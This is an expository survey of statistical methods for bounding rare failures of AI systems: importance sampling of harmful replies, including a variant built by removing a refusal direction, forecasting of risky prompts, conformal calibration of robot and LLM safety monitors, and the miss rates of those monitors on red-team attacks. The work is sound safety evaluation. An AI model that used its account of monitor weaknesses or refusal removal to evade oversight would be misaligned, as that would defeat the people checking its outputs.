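Importance sampling can still give a valid lower bound on the failure rate. The estimate is never negative and its average is at most the true rate, so by Markov's inequality it has at most a 5% chance of reaching 20 times the true rate. An estimate of one in 10,000 therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is at least one in 200,000. This holds for any sampling distribution Q that the testers fixed in advance, even one that can't produce some of the failures.

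An upper bound requires a limit on the weights P(z)/Q(z). In defensive sampling, testers draw a share λ of their cases from P, so Q(z) is at least λP(z) and no weight can exceed 1/λ. They can then replace the normal interval with a finite-sample inequality such as Hoeffding's.

### A million runs on school mathematics

In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) used importance sampling on mathematics problems that language models almost always solve. They generated about 100,000 versions of each of nine problem templates by changing the names and numbers. They tested three small models: Qwen2.5-Math-7B, gpt-oss-20b at low reasoning effort, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. In each run, a model answered one problem between 4 and 24 times, and the run counted as a failure if the majority answer was wrong or there was a tie.

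The failures clustered around a few values. On a template about juggling balls, about 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures involved the fraction 2/7, and Gemini repeatedly got 35 × 43 wrong. Kim and colleagues used the cross-entropy method to find such values. They began by sampling all values equally, then over ten rounds shifted probability towards those that appeared in failures. They mixed the resulting distribution with the original, which was given a weight of 10% to 50%.

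With one million runs per combination, the estimated failure rates ranged from 0.017% to 12.5%. On a template about fish, with 16 answers per vote, the rates were 0.025% for gpt-oss-20b, 0.033% for Gemini and 0.061% for Qwen. Importance sampling can thus distinguish models that all score above 99.9%. The lowest estimate is still 17 times the 0.001% maximum failure rate for "five nines" (99.999%) reliability.

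Direct sampling needed up to 156 times as many runs as importance sampling to get an interval of the same width. That maximum was for Gemini on one template, and the ratio was at most 18 for every other combination of model and template. On another template, where Gemini failed 2.6% of the time and its failures were more spread out, importance sampling needed almost as many runs as direct sampling.

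For the million runs, Kim and colleagues stored 16 to 40 answers to each problem and drew every vote from that store, with replacement, instead of generating new answers. Where no failure appeared, they report an upper bound of 0.00053%, the exact two-sided 99% binomial bound for a million trials without a failure. That bound describes the stored answers more than the model. A store with 16 answers to each of 100,000 problems contains only 100,000 non-overlapping votes of 16 answers. If none of those failed, the same formula would give a bound of 0.0053%, ten times as high.

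Kim and colleagues used normal intervals and checked them against a reference rate from a billion resampled votes. They calculated efficiency gains only for settings in which at least 98 of 100 intervals contained that rate. A developer with a new model has no reference rate, so they can't tell which settings to discard.

Because 10% of draws come from the original distribution, no weight exceeds 10, which makes a finite-sample guarantee easy to obtain. Qwen's estimate on the fish template was 0.0614%, plus or minus 0.0015 points. Hoeffding's inequality would put the upper bound at about 1.6% with 99% confidence, which is hardly useful. The empirical Bernstein inequality, which accounts for the observed variance, would put it at about 0.076%. Both bounds assume a million independent draws from the final mixture and still apply only to the stored answers.

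### Harmful replies to a single prompt

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability that a given prompt produces a harmful reply. It starts by directly sampling five open-weight models' replies to the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT, without jailbreaks. When the models always chose the most probable next token, between 0.3% and 16.6% of the requests produced a harmful reply, depending on the model. With 10,000 randomly sampled replies per request, between 17.9% and 99.5% of the requests produced at least one harmful reply.

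The importance sampling drew replies from Q, a less safe version of the same model. Q is the original model with a direction associated with refusing partly removed from its internal activations during generation. Mixing the two models' next-token probabilities, or switching back to the original after the first few tokens, can keep Q close to the original. The weight of a harmful reply is its probability under the original model divided by its probability under Q. Both are products of token probabilities, so anyone with access to the model's parameters can easily calculate the weight.

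The importance sampling estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 direct samples per prompt and needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. But the comparison left out prompts for which direct sampling found no harmful replies, where importance sampling would be most useful. For one prompt to Microsoft's Phi-4, the estimated probability of a harmful reply was about one in 200 billion, which is too small to check with any feasible amount of direct sampling.

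These estimates don't come with a guaranteed upper bound on the failure rate, and defensive mixing doesn't readily provide one. If the original model contributes half of every next-token probability, the weight can at most double with each token, to a limit of 2^100 over 100 tokens. Switching back to the original model after ten tokens lowers this limit to 1,024. If none of n replies from the altered model were harmful, the bound on the original model's rate would then be 1,024 times the usual 3/n. Lowering that bound to one in 10,000 would take about 31 million replies, compared with 30,000 sampled directly from the original model.

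Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, search for harmful replies and add up their probabilities. They represent all possible replies to a prompt as a tree in which each branch adds a token. The model gives a probability for every next token, so the probability of a partial reply is the product of the probabilities along its path. Every continuation of a harmful partial reply also counts as harmful, so they add the partial reply's whole probability to the total. The total is a lower bound on the true probability of harm, however much of the tree remains unexplored. The search favours branches that are probable and whose activations resemble those of harmful replies. If this guidance is poor, the bound will be lower but still valid.

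| | Angell and colleagues | Nazeri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Result | Estimate of the probability of a harmful reply | Certain lower bound on that probability |
| Prompts | Each of 313 harmful requests, plus some harmless questions that invite flattery or invented facts | A few individual prompts |
| Cost | 500 to 1,000 complete replies per prompt, after choosing the altered model | 1,000 tokens per setting, and about an hour on one H100 processor for all the settings of an experiment |
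| Access | Model weights | Token probabilities and internal activations |

The lower bounds of Nazeri and colleagues ranged from zero to about one in 750,000. Their upper bounds were exact binomial bounds from direct sampling with the same token budget. That budget covered only about 11 to 95 replies, so the upper bounds ranged from 3.8% to 28.4%. For one prompt to a small Llama model, the probability of harm could be anywhere from 4 in 10 million to 5.2%. A company that can tolerate one harmful reply in 10 million can conclude that this model fails its requirement, but a company that can tolerate one in 1,000 can't tell whether the model meets its requirement.

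In principle, the tree could also give an upper bound on the probability of harm, equal to 1 minus the total probability of all known harmless replies. To show that harm occurs less than 0.1% of the time, the search would have to list complete harmless replies with a combined probability of more than 99.9%. Long replies can vary in too many ways for the search to list enough of them.

The lower bound is certain only for the chosen definition of harm and sampling settings. Most experiments identified harm with a list of keywords, so a refusal that mentioned one would count as harmful. For the Llama prompt, lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.2 reduced the bound by a factor of about a trillion.

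A result for one prompt may also be a poor guide to the result for a reworded version. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 ordinary rewordings of each of 309 requests, none meant as a jailbreak. Rewording one request to Phi-4 raised the estimated probability of a harmful reply from about one in a million to 19%.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

A deployed model receives far more prompts than any evaluation contains, and some will be riskier than any in the test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict how risky the worst of them will be. They call the probability that a prompt produces a given behaviour its elicitation probability, p, and convert it to a score:

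ψ = −ln(−ln p).

The score rises with p. Let S(ψ) be the share of prompts that score above ψ. Jones and colleagues assume that for high scores the logarithm of this share follows a straight line, ln S(ψ) = aψ + b, where a is negative. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the evaluation. The score that only one prompt in n exceeds is then

ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a.

Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies ln p by the same factor, where p is the elicitation probability of the riskiest prompt. Suppose one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10⁻⁴. The size of the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps shrinking by a third with each tenfold increase, the riskiest prompt in 10,000 will have a probability of about 0.2%, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 1.7%. Developers could then predict a serious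 problem at deployment from an evaluation of 1,000 prompts, even if every reply had been harmless.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological topics, with 100,000 computer-written prompts per topic. They used between 100 and 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base versions. In most of these tests, they measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because it can be calculated without sampling replies.

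The tail method's forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 250, for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. With 1,000 evaluation prompts, the tail method's average error fell to a factor of about 20. Its forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, so the rest must have been off by more than a factor of 100 on average. The tail method's forecast was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

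In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues measured something closer to the quantity a developer cares about. They sampled replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a key piece of dangerous information. Their forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were off by an average of only 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1.5. They also predicted correctly 75% of the time whether that probability would exceed one half.

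These forecasting results are encouraging, but the forecasts have no uncertainty intervals, and the straight line is an assumption. Extreme value theory only partly supports that assumption. It shows that under fairly general conditions the maximum of many draws approaches one of three types of distribution, one of which, the Gumbel distribution, has the straight tail. Jones and colleagues expect this type by analogy with the way language models improve with more training, and many of their measured tails did look straight. But the theorem describes a limit, so it doesn't establish that the line already holds for the ten highest scores out of 1,000. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that an evaluation set might be too small to capture the extreme tail.

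No finite sample can confirm the shape of the tail beyond the sample's range. Suppose one prompt in 100,000 contains a trick that always produces the harmful behaviour. An evaluation of 1,000 prompts has a 99% chance of containing no such prompt, and its ten highest scores could still lie exactly on a straight line. The line in the earlier example would give a highest elicitation probability of about 6.5% among a million prompts, but the true value would almost certainly be 100%, since about ten of the million would contain the trick.

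A much weaker claim holds without any assumption about the tail. By the same argument as the exact binomial bound, testing 1,000 independent prompts gives 95% confidence that at most 0.3% of prompts are riskier than the riskiest one tested. Among 100,000 new prompts, up to about 300 could therefore be riskier, and the bound doesn't limit how risky they are. The forecast can estimate that only because it assumes the tail follows a line.

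Both the forecast and the weaker claim assume that new prompts come from the same distribution as the tested ones. Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who adapt to the model. Their main tests extrapolated by at most a factor of about 1,000, but they note that deployed models process billions of queries a day.

### The number of replies before an unsafe one

Some users regenerate a reply many times, so a developer may want to know how many replies a prompt can produce before one is unsafe. Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, predict a lower bound on that number for each prompt. For 90% of new prompts, the first unsafe reply is meant to come no earlier than the bound. If a prompt produces an unsafe reply once in 1,000 times, the first unsafe reply takes 1,000 replies on average, but the correct 90% bound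 is 106.

For many prompts, no unsafe reply appears before the testing budget runs out. Medical researchers have the same problem when a study ends while some patients are still alive, and Davidov and colleagues adapt methods from survival analysis to handle it. They first train a model to predict from a prompt how long the wait for an unsafe reply is likely to be. They then correct its predictions with conformal calibration, which uses held-out cases to set how cautious the predictions must be.

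For each calibration prompt, the trained model outputs a number of replies to sample, up to a fixed maximum. A weighted coin toss determines whether to sample that many or none. The probabilities are chosen to keep the expected total within budget, so prompts that need many replies tend to have a lower chance of being sampled. When an unsafe reply comes earlier than a candidate bound, it counts as an error, weighted by 1 divided by the probability that its prompt was sampled. This correction, also used in importance sampling, accounts for the prompts that received no samples. Davidov and colleagues choose the least cautious setting at which the estimated error rate is at most 10%.

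The guarantee holds at the actual number of calibration prompts, m, and does not require the trained model to be accurate. With probability at least 1 − δ over the data, the share of new prompts for which the bound holds is at least

90% − √((2γ² + 5) ln(1/δ) / m),

where γ is the largest possible weight. In their main experiment m was about 19,900. If every calibration prompt received its samples, γ would be 1, and the guaranteed share at 95% confidence would be about 87%. If some prompts had only a one-in-ten chance of receiving samples, γ would be 10 and the guaranteed share would fall to about 72%. Saving on samples therefore weakens the guarantee.

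That experiment used RealToxicityPrompts, a set of 99,442 sentence openings for testing whether a model continues them with toxic text. Davidov and colleagues generated about 30 million continuations with Llama 3.2 1B, a small model, and identified the toxic ones with an automatic classifier. Over five runs, the observed share was near 90% at every budget they tried. Without calibration, the bounds were too cautious. A simpler way of allocating samples gave erratic and sometimes invalid bounds when the budget was small. After calibration, computing a bound for a new prompt takes one call to the trained model and no further sampling.

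The guarantee doesn't require successive replies to be independent, which is useful when each attempt depends on earlier ones. It assumes that the prompts are independent draws from one distribution and that the classifier's labels are correct. It also holds only on average over prompts. If 10% of prompts came from attackers and the bound were too high for every one of them, the bounds could still hold for 90% of prompts overall. Davidov and colleagues warn that a developer can't select the prompts with the highest bounds and assume that 90% of those bounds will hold.

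## A robot warning system set from thirty dangerous situations

The calibration step that Davidov and colleagues used comes from conformal prediction, a family of methods that Vladimir Vovk and others introduced in 1999. These methods use held-out cases to give a finite-sample guarantee for the output of any trained model. Luo, Zhao and colleagues used them to set alarm thresholds for robots in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (2023). They asked whether about 30 examples of dangerous situations were enough to guarantee a miss rate below 5%.

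The main example is a car that should warn its driver when another vehicle is about to come too close. Prediction software forecasts where nearby vehicles will go, and the warning system gives each forecast a score, with higher scores for closer predicted approaches. A situation is unsafe if the other vehicle would actually come too close without a warning. Because the forecasts are sometimes wrong, some unsafe situations get low scores. Engineers must choose the score at which the alarm sounds.

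### Too few cases to check a fixed threshold

Suppose the engineers fix the threshold in advance, test it on 30 unsafe situations, and find that the system catches all of them. The true miss rate could still be as high as 9.5%, by the exact binomial bound at 95% confidence, so the test can't establish a miss rate below 5%.

Yet Luo and colleagues prove that engineers can guarantee a miss rate below 5% if they use the same 30 situations to choose the threshold. This is puzzling because, as the researchers point out, choosing a safe threshold should be at least as hard as checking one.

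### The ranking argument

The engineers calculate the scores of the 30 unsafe situations, which form the calibration set, and put the threshold at the lowest one. From then on, the alarm sounds whenever a score is at least that high. When a new unsafe situation arises, there are 31 unsafe scores. If the situations are exchangeable, so that every order is equally likely, the new score is as likely to be the lowest as any of the others. The system misses the new situation only if its score is the lowest of all, so

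P(miss) ≤ 1/31 ≈ 3.2%.

More generally, if the threshold is the k-th lowest of n unsafe scores, the probability of a miss is at most k/(n + 1). With 19 unsafe scores and the threshold at the lowest, the bound is exactly 5%. With fewer than 19, this method can guarantee a miss probability of at most 5% only if the alarm always sounds.

A threshold that misses 5% of the calibration cases will, on average, miss more than 5% of new ones. With 20 calibration cases, missing one puts the threshold at the second-lowest score, and the true miss rate then averages 2/21, or 9.5%. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) gives a formula for this kind of shortfall, which is largest for small calibration sets.

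The ranking argument holds for any forecasts and any score. It also holds however common unsafe situations are, because the threshold is set using only unsafe ones. Engineers can therefore seek out unsafe situations, as long as the ones they find resemble those the car will meet.

Because the argument works for any score, other researchers have used it with very different monitors. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* scores a trajectory by comparing its distances to the nearest unsafe and nearest safe trajectories on record. *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) starts from a model that takes as input a camera image with the car's planned path drawn on it. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) applies a related method to language-model prompts, which its classifier sorts into a safe class and 13 categories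 of risk.

### An average over calibration sets

The 3.2% is a probability over both the draw of the 30 calibration cases and the draw of the new one. Once the engineers have their 30 cases, the threshold and its true miss rate are fixed, and that rate may be higher or lower than 3.2%. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) warns that a guarantee that holds on average does not ensure a low error rate for the calibration set actually drawn.

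For independent cases, it is easy to calculate how much the miss rate varies from one calibration set to another. Consider the share r of unsafe situations with the lowest scores. The miss rate exceeds r only if none of the 30 calibration cases comes from that share, so

P(true miss rate > r) = (1 − r)³⁰.

If 1,000 teams each collected their own 30 cases, about 215 of them would have a miss rate above 5%, and about 42 would have one above 10%. Half would have a miss rate below 2.3%, and the average would be 3.2%. Setting the formula equal to 5% gives r = 9.5%, the same upper bound as for the fixed threshold. The two claims about 30 cases are therefore compatible. The conformal guarantee applies to the average miss rate across teams, and no team can tell from its 30 cases whether its own miss rate is above 5%.

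A fixed threshold has the same miss rate whichever cases the engineers draw, so averaging over draws does not limit that rate. When the calibration cases determine the threshold, a score that detects danger poorly leads to a lower threshold. The miss-rate guarantee still holds, but the system raises more false alarms.

Luo and colleagues argue that the on-average guarantee suits an individual driver, who will rarely face more than one potential collision, but may be less reassuring to a company with a large fleet, because the situations its cars meet may be correlated. Even if the situations are independent, all the cars share one threshold, and a miss is evidence that this threshold is too high. After one miss, the probability that the system misses the next unsafe situation therefore rises from 1 in 31 to 1 in 16. A company that screens millions of chatbot requests with one monitor has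 the same problem.

A larger calibration set makes the miss rate more predictable. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) recommends about 1,000 cases for most purposes. At that size, a method that aims to be right 90% of the time will typically be right 88% to 92% of the time. But even with more data, the miss rate will often exceed the target. With 1,000 unsafe cases and a target of 5%, the standard conformal threshold has a true miss rate above 5% for about 48% of calibration sets, though usually by less than 1.5 percentage points.

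### The 59-case rule

A high-confidence guarantee bounds the miss rate for all but a fraction δ of possible calibration sets. With the threshold at the lowest of n unsafe scores, the miss rate exceeds ε with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, so the engineers need

(1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ δ, or n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − ε).

A miss rate of at most 5% with 95% confidence requires n = 59 unsafe cases. A fixed threshold would need the same number of trials without a miss. The table gives the smallest number of unsafe cases for other tolerances. The last column applies Hoeffding's inequality to a fixed threshold that misses none of the test cases.

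| Tolerated miss rate | On average | 95% confidence, exact | 95% confidence, Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 | 150 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 | 600 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 | 14,979 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 | about 1.5 million |

Luo and colleagues compare the first and last columns and conclude that the number of cases required grows as 1/ε for conformal prediction and as 1/ε² for standard learning theory. Most of that difference comes from using Hoeffding's inequality instead of the exact bound. With the exact bound, a high-confidence guarantee requires only about three times as many cases as the on-average guarantee, though the cases must be i.i.d. and not just exchangeable.

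The 59-case rule is much older than conformal prediction. In the early 1940s, Samuel Wilks worked out how large a sample must be for its extreme values to serve as tolerance limits, which contain a stated share of the population. Nuclear engineers apply his formula to simulated reactor accidents. If they run a simulation 59 times with randomly varied inputs, they can be 95% confident that at least 95% of all possible runs would stay below the highest temperature they saw. According to *Wilks' formula applied to computational tools*, the method is popular because it is simple and fits well into established regulatory frameworks. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, notes that classical statistics already had tolerance regions with on-average guarantees and others with high-confidence guarantees, and shows that conformal methods can provide either kind.

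The same formula appears in Neyman-Pearson classification, which keeps the more serious kind of error below a limit and then makes the other kind as rare as possible. In *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)*, Tong, Feng and Li (2016) simulated the common practice of choosing a threshold whose observed error is at most 5%. Across 1,000 datasets of 1,000 cases each, only about half of the resulting classifiers had a true error below 5%. Cross-validation, which averages the observed error over several subsets of the data, did no better.

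Their remedy is to allow fewer errors on the calibration set. If the threshold misses m of n calibration cases, the probability that the true miss rate exceeds the limit ε is at most the probability that a binomial count with n trials and rate ε is m or lower. The engineers choose the largest m for which this bound is at most δ. For 95% confidence that the miss rate is at most 5%, they can allow no misses with 59 cases, one with 93 and two with 124. With 1,000 cases they can allow 38, compared with 49 under the on-average guarantee, so requiring high confidence reduces the allowance relatively little when data are plentiful. Tong and colleagues also give minimum counts for two other settings, but swap them. The formula gives 45 cases for a 5% limit at 90% confidence and 29 for a 10% limit at 95%. *Tensor Neyman-Pearson Classification* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) still uses this algorithm,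 with default values of 10% for both ε and δ.

One of the real applications in Tong and colleagues also sets its threshold from 30 cases. They used historical data to predict the start of state-led mass killings, which occurred in 60 of 6,365 records, and their method reserves half of those 60 for setting the threshold. Even at 90% confidence, 30 cases can't support a limit below 7.4% on the share of mass killings missed. If political scientists want false alarms on no more than 40% of the other records, Tong and colleagues suggest a limit of 20% for the best of three classifiers.

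Engineers have also used the high-confidence conformal theorem to bound the failure rate of a fixed control system. *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals* (Coppola and Mazo, 2025) criticises three papers that did so and recommends ordinary binomial intervals, such as Clopper-Pearson, instead. A run of a fixed system either succeeds or fails, so there is no threshold to adjust. The conformal method predicts a set of possible outcomes for the next run, and after too many failures in calibration it predicts "success or failure", which is always correct. The theorem can therefore hold even for a system that fails half the time. The objection is mainly about interpretation, because if engineers decide in advance how many failures they will accept, the same binomial formula does limit the chance that they approve a system whose failure rate is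 too high.

### Tests on cars and a robot arm

Luo and colleagues tested their method on two public driving datasets. nuScenes has 952 scenes of 20 seconds each from Boston and Singapore, and the Lyft dataset has about 16,000 of 25 seconds each. Nearby vehicles in a scene influence each other, so they took only one trajectory from each scene to make the cases exchangeable. They used an existing program, Trajectron++, to make the forecasts. The calibration sets contained 50 to 70 unsafe cases for nuScenes and about 50 for Lyft.

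Each experiment was run 100 times, with a new random split of the data each time. The average miss rate stayed within the theoretical bound and within one or two percentage points of the target. On nuScenes, the false alarm rate was well below 1%. The method can thus produce a useful warning system from a few dozen unsafe cases when the score separates safe from unsafe situations well.

Averaging over 100 splits tests the on-average guarantee, but it doesn't show how far a single team's miss rate may be from the average. Luo and colleagues also report the variance in miss rate between splits on the Lyft data. At a target of 4%, it was 0.0019, which they describe as low, but that corresponds to a standard deviation of 4.4 percentage points, more than the target. Some of this variation comes from the small test sets, and some comes from real differences between thresholds, as the formula for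 30 cases predicts.

The second task was to warn when a robot arm would fail to pick up an object. A neural network estimated each grasp's probability of success, and a low probability triggered the alarm. At a target miss rate of 5%, the system missed 5% of failed grasps and raised false alarms on 11% of successful ones. At a target of 10%, it missed 10% and raised false alarms on 4%. The supplement to *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo et al.) reports a dataset of about 500,000 attempts, half of them used for calibration. With this much data, the 11% false-alarm rate reflects how much the scores of good and bad grasps overlap, and more calibration cases would not reduce it.

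Luo and colleagues then replaced the network's estimate with random numbers. The miss rate stayed within its bound, but the false-alarm rate rose to between 90% and 95%. An alarm that sounds at random 95% of the time misses only 5% of failures, so a monitor can meet a conformal guarantee on misses and still be useless. Engineers have to measure the false-alarm rate separately.

### False alarms when the tolerance is too small

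With too few unsafe cases, even a perfect score cannot prevent false alarms. Luo and colleagues prove that if a warning system uses only the ranking of a new score among T unsafe scores, and guarantees a miss rate of at most ε,

false-alarm rate ≥ 1 − (T + 1)ε.

The score of a new unsafe situation is equally likely to take any of T + 1 ranks relative to the T unsafe scores already collected. If the system gives no alarm at even one rank, it misses unsafe situations with probability at least 1/(T + 1). To get below that, it must sometimes raise the alarm regardless of the score. With T = 30 and a tolerated miss rate of 1%, it must do so at least 69% of the time, in safe situations as well as unsafe ones. At a tolerated miss rate of 0.1%, the minimum false-alarm rate is about 97%.

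The bound drops to zero once T reaches 1/ε − 1, which is 99 cases for a tolerance of 1%. Luo and colleagues proved the bound only for systems that use rankings and conjecture that it holds for all systems. A developer with prior knowledge about the distribution of scores might do better, but her guarantee would depend on that knowledge.

### Different kinds of danger

The limit on the overall miss rate, like the bounds of Davidov and colleagues, need not hold for each kind of danger separately. Suppose 3% of dangerous driving situations happen in rain, and rain makes the forecasts so inaccurate that these situations all score lower than any dangerous situation in dry weather. A set of 30 calibration cases has a 40% chance of including none in rain. If it includes none, the threshold will be above the score of every dangerous situation in rain, and the car will never warn of them. The bound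 of 1 in 31 still holds, because it covers all dangerous situations together.

The standard remedy is to calibrate each group separately. Vovk tested this on a spam filter with an overall error target of 5%. Over eight random splits, the ordinary method made errors on 3.6% of legitimate emails and 9.1% of spam. With separate calibration, the error rate was about 5.1% for each. Luo and colleagues already do this in part, because they set their threshold from unsafe cases alone. If they calibrated on safe and unsafe cases together, the method would control only the combined error rate, and the miss rate could be far higher.

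If the engineers divide unsafe situations into kinds, each kind needs its own calibration cases. With ten of the 30 situations in each of three kinds, the ranking argument gives a miss rate of at most 9.1% on average for each kind, and the upper bound at 95% confidence is 26%. To be 95% confident in a 5% limit for each of five kinds separately, the engineers would need 59 cases of each, or 295 in total. To be 95% confident that all five limits hold at once, they would need 90 of each, or 450 in total. Vovk advises keeping at least about 100 cases in a typical category.

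Engineers also cannot divide situations into ever smaller groups until each situation has its own guarantee. Vovk proves that if inputs vary continuously, so that no exact input has a positive probability of recurring, a method with a 5% error limit for each individual input must include each possible label at least 95% of the time. Such a warning system would have to treat almost any situation as possibly unsafe. The engineers therefore have to decide in advance which kinds of danger need separate limits, and any kind they did not think of will not have one.

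## Alarm thresholds for language-model outputs and agents

A language model writes its reply a piece at a time, so a monitor that checks the reply as it is written produces a new score at every step and has to decide each time whether to stop the model. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) shows how to set an alarm threshold for these repeated decisions.

### From a safety score to an alarm

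At each step, a second model, the verifier, reads the text so far and estimates the probability that the output is safe. A step can be a token (a word or part of one), a line of reasoning or a turn in a conversation. The monitor raises an alarm at the first step where the estimate falls below a threshold λ, which is the same for every step.

A safe reply therefore gets a false alarm exactly when its lowest score is below λ. If a reply's scores are 0.97, 0.91, 0.64 and 0.88, a threshold of 0.7 stops it at the third step, and a threshold of 0.6 lets it finish. Calibration uses only each reply's lowest score, so the scores within a reply can depend on one another in any way.

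Raising λ catches more unsafe replies but also interrupts more safe ones. Engineers collect a calibration set of safe replies and look for the highest λ that keeps the false-alarm rate within a tolerance ε.

### Two rules for the threshold

One rule is conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Conformal Risk Control*. Let R̂(λ) be the share of the n safe calibration replies that get a false alarm at λ. The engineers choose the highest λ for which

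n/(n + 1) × R̂(λ) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ ε.

If k of the n calibration replies get a false alarm, the left-hand side is (k + 1)/(n + 1), which counts one extra reply as a false alarm. With a tolerance of 1%, at least 99 safe replies are needed even if none of them gets a false alarm. For yes-or-no errors like these, the rule gives the same threshold and the same on-average guarantee as the ranking argument for the robot warning system.

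Conformal risk control also works for errors that come in degrees, such as the share of a reply's harmful passages that the monitor lets through. The loss, the number that measures the error, must have a maximum and must never increase as the setting becomes more cautious. If the engineers already knew the loss of the next case, they could choose the setting at which the average loss over all n + 1 cases was at most ε. If the cases are exchangeable, the next one is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so its expected loss at that setting would be at most ε. Because the engineers don't know its loss, the rule assumes the maximum, which can only make the setting more cautious. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested this on a program that marks polyps in medical images, with a limit of 10% on the share of polyp pixels it missed. With 1,000 calibration images, the missed share averaged 9.87% over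 1,000 random splits, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points.

Under the other rule, the engineers calculate an upper confidence bound on the true false-alarm rate for each candidate λ, at confidence 1 − δ. They choose the highest λ whose bound is at most ε, which gives a high-confidence guarantee. At a tolerance of 1% and 95% confidence, they need at least 299 safe replies, and if they have exactly 299, none can have triggered a false alarm. Schirmer and colleagues use the Hoeffding-Bentkus bound, which equals the exact binomial bound when there are no errors.

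With more data, both rules allow some errors in calibration. For 1,000 safe replies and a tolerance of 1%, conformal risk control allows up to nine false alarms. The Hoeffding-Bentkus bound allows up to three, and the exact binomial bound would allow up to four.

The engineers can try many thresholds on the same data without a correction like the one for 20 versions of the request monitor, because the true false-alarm rate can only rise as λ rises. The rule goes wrong only if it chooses a threshold beyond the point where the true rate passes ε. For that to happen, the confidence bound must already be too low at that point, which has a probability of at most δ however many thresholds the engineers try.

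### Mathematics, red-team conversations and FineHarm

Schirmer and colleagues tested both rules on three kinds of output.

| Data | What counts as unsafe | Verifier |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, step-by-step solutions by Claude Haiku 4.5 and Mistral-7B | A wrong final answer | A Qwen model trained to score reasoning steps |
| Anthropic's red-team conversations, with several turns each | A successful attack, according to ratings of the conversations | Llama Guard, a general safety classifier |
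| FineHarm, single replies | A harmful reply | A small Qwen model fine-tuned on FineHarm to score every token |

They compared the two rules with two versions of the e-valuator, a more elaborate monitor that trains a separate classifier for each step. Each classifier estimates how much better the scores so far fit an unsafe output than a safe one. E-valuator-anytime uses a fixed alarm level from the theory of e-values, while e-valuator-PAC sets its level from additional held-out data.

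On the mathematics problems, conformal risk control kept the average false-alarm rate within the tolerance, and the upper-bound rule and e-valuator-PAC also stayed within their limits. E-valuator-anytime exceeded its limit on Mistral's solutions at tolerances of 5% and 10%, probably because its guarantee requires exact probability ratios and the classifiers only estimate them. The upper-bound rule detected about as many wrong solutions as e-valuator-PAC. Both simple rules raised their correct alarms about halfway through the solution, much earlier than the e-valuators.

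Each monitor's average delay covers only the unsafe outputs it caught, so comparing these averages can be misleading. A monitor that catches only the solutions that go wrong early will look fast.

All the monitors kept false alarms within their limits on the harmful conversations and replies too. Their power, the share of unsafe outputs they flagged, was close to 100% on FineHarm but stayed below 80% on the red-team conversations. E-valuator-PAC had the highest power on the red-team data, and the two simple rules had the highest on FineHarm. Schirmer and colleagues attribute the gap between the datasets to the verifiers, since only the FineHarm verifier had been trained for its data and task. They found a similar gap on mathematics when they replaced the verifier with Mistral's own token probabilities, which took no extra computation to obtain. Power at a false-alarm rate of about 30% then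 fell from over 90% to around 50%.

More than a fifth of the successful attacks in the red-team data therefore raised no alarm, although the false-alarm guarantee held. The guarantee does not limit missed attacks, so even a monitor that never raised an alarm would satisfy it.

A company that wants to limit misses can apply the same two rules to a calibration set of unsafe outputs and choose the lowest λ that meets the limit. It then needs at least 99 or 299 unsafe outputs for a 1% limit. Schirmer and colleagues did this for mathematics. Misses stayed within the limit, but the false-alarm rate was high when the tolerated miss rate was low. With a single threshold, the company can choose only one of the two error rates and has to accept the resulting value of the other.

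### Choosing among many settings

Both rules require the error to move in only one direction as the setting changes, but some error measures can move in both. If a company counts a miss as ten points and a false alarm as one, a more sensitive threshold lowers the loss on unsafe replies and raises it on safe ones. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that without this one-way movement, conformal risk control can produce an average loss arbitrarily close to the maximum.

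One repair replaces each case's loss at a given setting with the worst loss at that setting or any more cautious one. The new loss moves in only one direction, which restores the guarantee, but the chosen setting can be far too cautious if the original loss goes up and down a lot. A second repair corrects only the average loss. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) explains that this repair gives a lower curve and compares it directly with the limit, without the extra 1/(n + 1). Its guarantee holds only as the amount of data grows without bound, so a company with 300 cases can't rely on it. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) splits the original proof into two steps. The first shows that a loss that moves in one direction makes the chosen setting stable, meaning that leaving out one case does not worsen the result. The second shows that stability gives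 the guarantee, so this step also applies to methods that are stable for some other reason.

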